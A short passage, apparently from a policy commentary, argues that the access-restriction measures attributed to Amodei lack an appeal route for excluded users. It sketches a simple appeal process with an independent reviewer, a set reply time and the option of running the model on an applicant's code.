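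None of the measures that Amodei listed would let an excluded user appeal, though a simple appeal process would not require a new law. A hospital or a software maintainer could state what it wants to protect and how it would secure its access, and someone who had not made the first decision would have to reply within a set time, for example two weeks. If the company could not safely give the applicant access, it could offer to run the model on the applicant's code and send back the results.
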